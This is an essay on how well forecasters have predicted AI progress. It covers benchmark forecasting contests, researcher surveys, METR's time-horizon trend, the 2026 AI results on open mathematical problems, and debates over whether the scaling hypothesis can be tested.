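If researchers understand how scaling and feedback produce abilities, they should be able to predict what the next models will do. Since 2021, forecasters have published enough dated, numerical predictions about AI that others can check their accuracy.

### Contests on test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on four AI tests through Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. One test was MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had compiled, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the June 2022 result was 50.3%, roughly the level forecast for 2025. The forecasters also underestimated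 progress on the MMLU exam, predicting 57% when the result was 68%. They overestimated progress on only one test, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

The forecast for MATH was far too low because of a result that Google released on the day the question closed. Its language model Minerva, which had extra training on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, scored 50.3%. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the same forecast would have been somewhat too high.

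Hypermind limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which probably made the errors look worse. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023, which were much more accurate, and explained his reasoning. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a MATH result of 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and an MMLU result at the 66th percentile. He had identified most of the sources of improvement, but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that just combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%.

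A larger tournament in 2022 included 169 domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting track records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
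| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvement in language models led to all four results, so the forecasters made something closer to one large error than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' estimates would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of all four happening, and the experts' estimates about 1 in 500. The same forecasters greatly overestimated how much carbon would be captured and how cheap green hydrogen would become, so they weren't cautious about technology in general.

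Over all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. Their accuracy also did not correlate with their views on long-term risks, so a good short-term record is little help in deciding whose date for general intelligence to trust.

More recent forecasts have been closer. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard maths problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the best model got 72.6%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, their forecast was 20 points too low.

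Whether forecasts are too high or too low depends on what people are forecasting. An analysis for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that earlier forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other indicators, such as computing power and the number of publications. Its author doubted that all of these other indicators had much to do with AI progress, since the TOP500 list of supercomputers, for example, mostly covers machines used for numerical work.

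### Surveys of researchers

Forecasts of general intelligence can be checked for consistency and for change over time, though not yet for accuracy. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the date was 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, soon after the release of ChatGPT, having barely changed in the previous six years.

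Some respondents to the same survey forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their answer was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so this date should be close to the one for tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents have no settled view.

In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and asked more directly about the scaling hypothesis. 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, whereas many people at the leading companies expect that it will. The survey result is hard to interpret because "current approaches" could mean pretraining alone or could include the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Someone who took the narrower meaning could agree with the 76% and still expect general intelligence soon.

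### METR's time horizons

Extending a trend requires no theory, and it did at least as well as the experts in the 2022 tournament. The most widely used trend for AI agents is METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it.

People and AI agents attempt the same tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve for each agent. If a task takes a person time t, the curve can be written as

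chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, an agent would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long an agent can work by itself, and an agent doesn't have an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer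 could do in two hours.

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, and possibly faster since 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, or about 6.5-fold growth a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

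The best public model in March 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes. If that horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 2.6 hours by February 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is about twice the forecast.

Cotra knew about the faster trend, but her forecast was still too low. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she abandoned this forecast as much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. Forecasts have also been too high. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments for expecting a horizon of eight hours by August 2025,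 because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released that month, reached little more than two hours.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems to be measured more reliably than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

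Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may also not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI varies with human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model whose time horizon rose through the two-to-30-minute range would appear to improve very fast.

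The tasks have also become too easy. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026, so those tasks could not have settled Cotra's original forecast. Kinniment and colleagues described capabilities as getting harder to measure, and their November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check, but it is weak evidence about progress on other kinds of work.

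Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the extrapolations greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. By his calculation, that is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes that OpenAI's data on its internal tasks imply.

Some of this gap may come from how the comparison was made. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from another index, not measured by METR, and some internal tasks may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to average 80%. METR itself says its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that agents do worse on messy tasks. So the trend has been useful for forecasting the next result on METR's own tasks, although its forecasts have usually been too low. But it is a poor guide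 to how much of a researcher's job AI can do.

### The mathematical results of 2026

The AI proofs of 2026 are a harder test for forecasters, because no existing trend measured progress on famous open problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months. The previous record was four in a whole year. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

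Researchers as a group did not expect this. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, they gave even odds that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so their forecast was about 24 years too late.

A few mathematicians and computer scientists came much closer. In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that he expected the AI of 2026, properly used, to be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who works on automated mathematics, had expected a superhuman AI mathematician by about 2029, and in 2024 he moved the date to 2026. These forecasts were impressive, but so many people were guessing at dates that some would have been right by luck. Neither Tao nor Szegedy predicted how many open problems would be solved, and none of the contests described above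 included that question.

AI systems had already shown signs of rapid progress in mathematics. In 2024 a DeepMind system finished one point short of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard. The best score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 2% to about 41% in roughly a year. But all these problems had known answers, and nobody knew what score on them would mean a system could prove something new. Attempts at open problems didn't show a trend either, because they usually earn no partial credit.

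Djbinder found no support for some people's expectation that AI would be good mainly at finding counterexamples, where a computer can search through many candidates. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Even with hindsight, there is no easy way to tell from the kind of problem which ones AI would solve.

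### Whether a loss curve counts as understanding

In conversations published in late 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, debated how predictable AI progress is. Christiano expected progress to be fairly continuous. He argued that many people are trying to build useful systems, so before one system does something remarkable, another will usually do it a little worse. He thought forecasters could therefore learn a lot by extending trends. Yudkowsky replied that people can nearly always find a smooth curve afterwards, and that the smooth fall in loss had not let anyone predict what GPT-3 would be able to do.

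Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a near-term event on which they disagreed enough to bet. The clearest was an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. When this happened, the surprisal (the penalty used in training language models) was about 3.6 bits for Christiano's forecast, at most 2.6 for Yudkowsky's, and 5.4 for the superforecasters' 2.3%. The result favors Yudkowsky, but one bit is very weak evidence about a general theory. The near miss in 2024 even fits Christiano's view that progress is continuous, since a slightly worse system did come first, although progress was faster than he expected.

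Yudkowsky repeated his complaint in a 2026 remark about OpenAI's loss record, which Mowshowitz quotes. He said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had foreseen which capabilities would go with which loss. This is slightly too strong if it covers test scores, because OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming results, but it seems right about abilities that smaller models lacked, such as proving famous conjectures.

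The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. Experiments could refute the weak hypothesis by showing that the loss curve flattens, but they consider it uninteresting unless loss is related to ability. The strong hypothesis, as they define it, is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly. They argue that no experiment can refute it because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. If a large model lacks some ability, a supporter can always answer that a larger one will have it.

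Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that researchers have valid measures of the abilities in question. Psychologists trust an IQ test partly because people who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on others. Journalists reported an IQ of 150 for GPT-4, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the number effectively meaningless because language models' results don't show the same pattern of correlations. Tests of whether apes understand other minds make sense because cooperation and competition shaped apes' evolution, but there is no similar account of what a language model's abilities are for.

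The best reply is that the strong hypothesis doesn't require abilities to arrive unpredictably, and that specifying a task and a limit on training computation makes it testable. The prediction that some larger model will eventually do original mathematics can't be refuted unless it specifies, for example, that 10²⁷ training operations will be enough. The worry about measurement is also weaker for achievements that matter in themselves. A proof that passes a proof checker is correct whether or not producing it demonstrates some underlying faculty, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves say that cognitive ability ultimately shows in reliable success in action.

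Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's criticism therefore applies to how people usually state the hypothesis and doesn't show that it is false. The criticism also applies to Pachocki's forecast of transformative capabilities, which is precise about the loss but lets critics and supporters disagree about whether the capabilities arrived. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their predictions and choice of measures before an experiment, as many social scientists do.

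### What the builders say they understand

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's Pachocki calls the study of deep learning "largely an experimental science". The company tries to design principled algorithms and make testable predictions, but its large training runs "are experiments", and the results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but cannot describe the whole.

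He also writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalization, meaning how a model will act in situations unlike its training, and that the company probably can't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. This is a problem for safety as well as forecasting, because developers can reward good behaviour in the cases they think of but can't calculate what the model will do in others.

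Pachocki is nevertheless confident about the general direction. Around 2017, OpenAI saw consistent returns to scaling in several projects, including self-play, robotics and language modelling, and reorganised its research around scaling. He sees the new algorithms since then largely as discoveries made along the way. Based on internal results, he has a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed until AI systems drive their own improvement. He can hold both views because a long-run trend may be reliable even if nobody can explain the individual results.

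Other researchers think they understand the main reason scaling works. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in 2023 that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this the compression hypothesis and acknowledge some evidence for it. For example, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, and experimenters showed that this representation affected its moves.

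They are less convinced by the mathematical support. The argument assumes that a model that predicts new data well must be simple in some sense, and that the simplest model must be something like a simulation of the world. But simplicity is hard to define. The function sin(ωx) has only one parameter, ω, yet it can fit any pattern of positive and negative values on any number of suitably chosen points. Counting parameters therefore doesn't measure the kind of simplicity the theorems require, and researchers have done little to measure that simplicity in trained models.

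Kaplan and Simon's team are more optimistic than Pachocki. Kaplan trusts loss as a forecast of a base model's strength, and Simon's team expects a theory of training to emerge. Both positions are compatible with Pachocki's, because researchers can understand averages well without understanding how models generalize to new situations. They disagree mostly about how much the averages explain. Sutskever's argument gives a reason to expect a model's understanding to improve as its loss falls, but no way to calculate which part of the world the model will understand next.

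### What each level of understanding allows people to forecast

Researchers can often explain an ability after it appears, but the explanation predicts nothing unless someone uses it to make a definite forecast of the next result. Steinhardt made such a forecast in 2022 and, by doing so, found that his account of progress had left out the growth in training data.

Averages are the easiest thing to forecast. If the training method stays fixed, developers can predict loss very accurately before a run finishes. Forecasts of broader averages are less reliable because methods change. METR's trend continued in the same direction, but after less than a year its central estimate was more than four times what the original rate implied.

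Forecasts of a particular ability have been more accurate when models already had some of it. When a test existed and models could do part of it, median forecasts for 2025 ranged from nearly exact to about 20 points too low. Forecasts were far worse for abilities that no model had shown, and the surveyed researchers' date for a major mathematical breakthrough was wrong by decades.

Knowing what changes inside a network has so far hardly helped anyone make forecasts about leading models. Nanda's team worked out exactly how a small network does addition, but still could not predict when the network would learn to do it.
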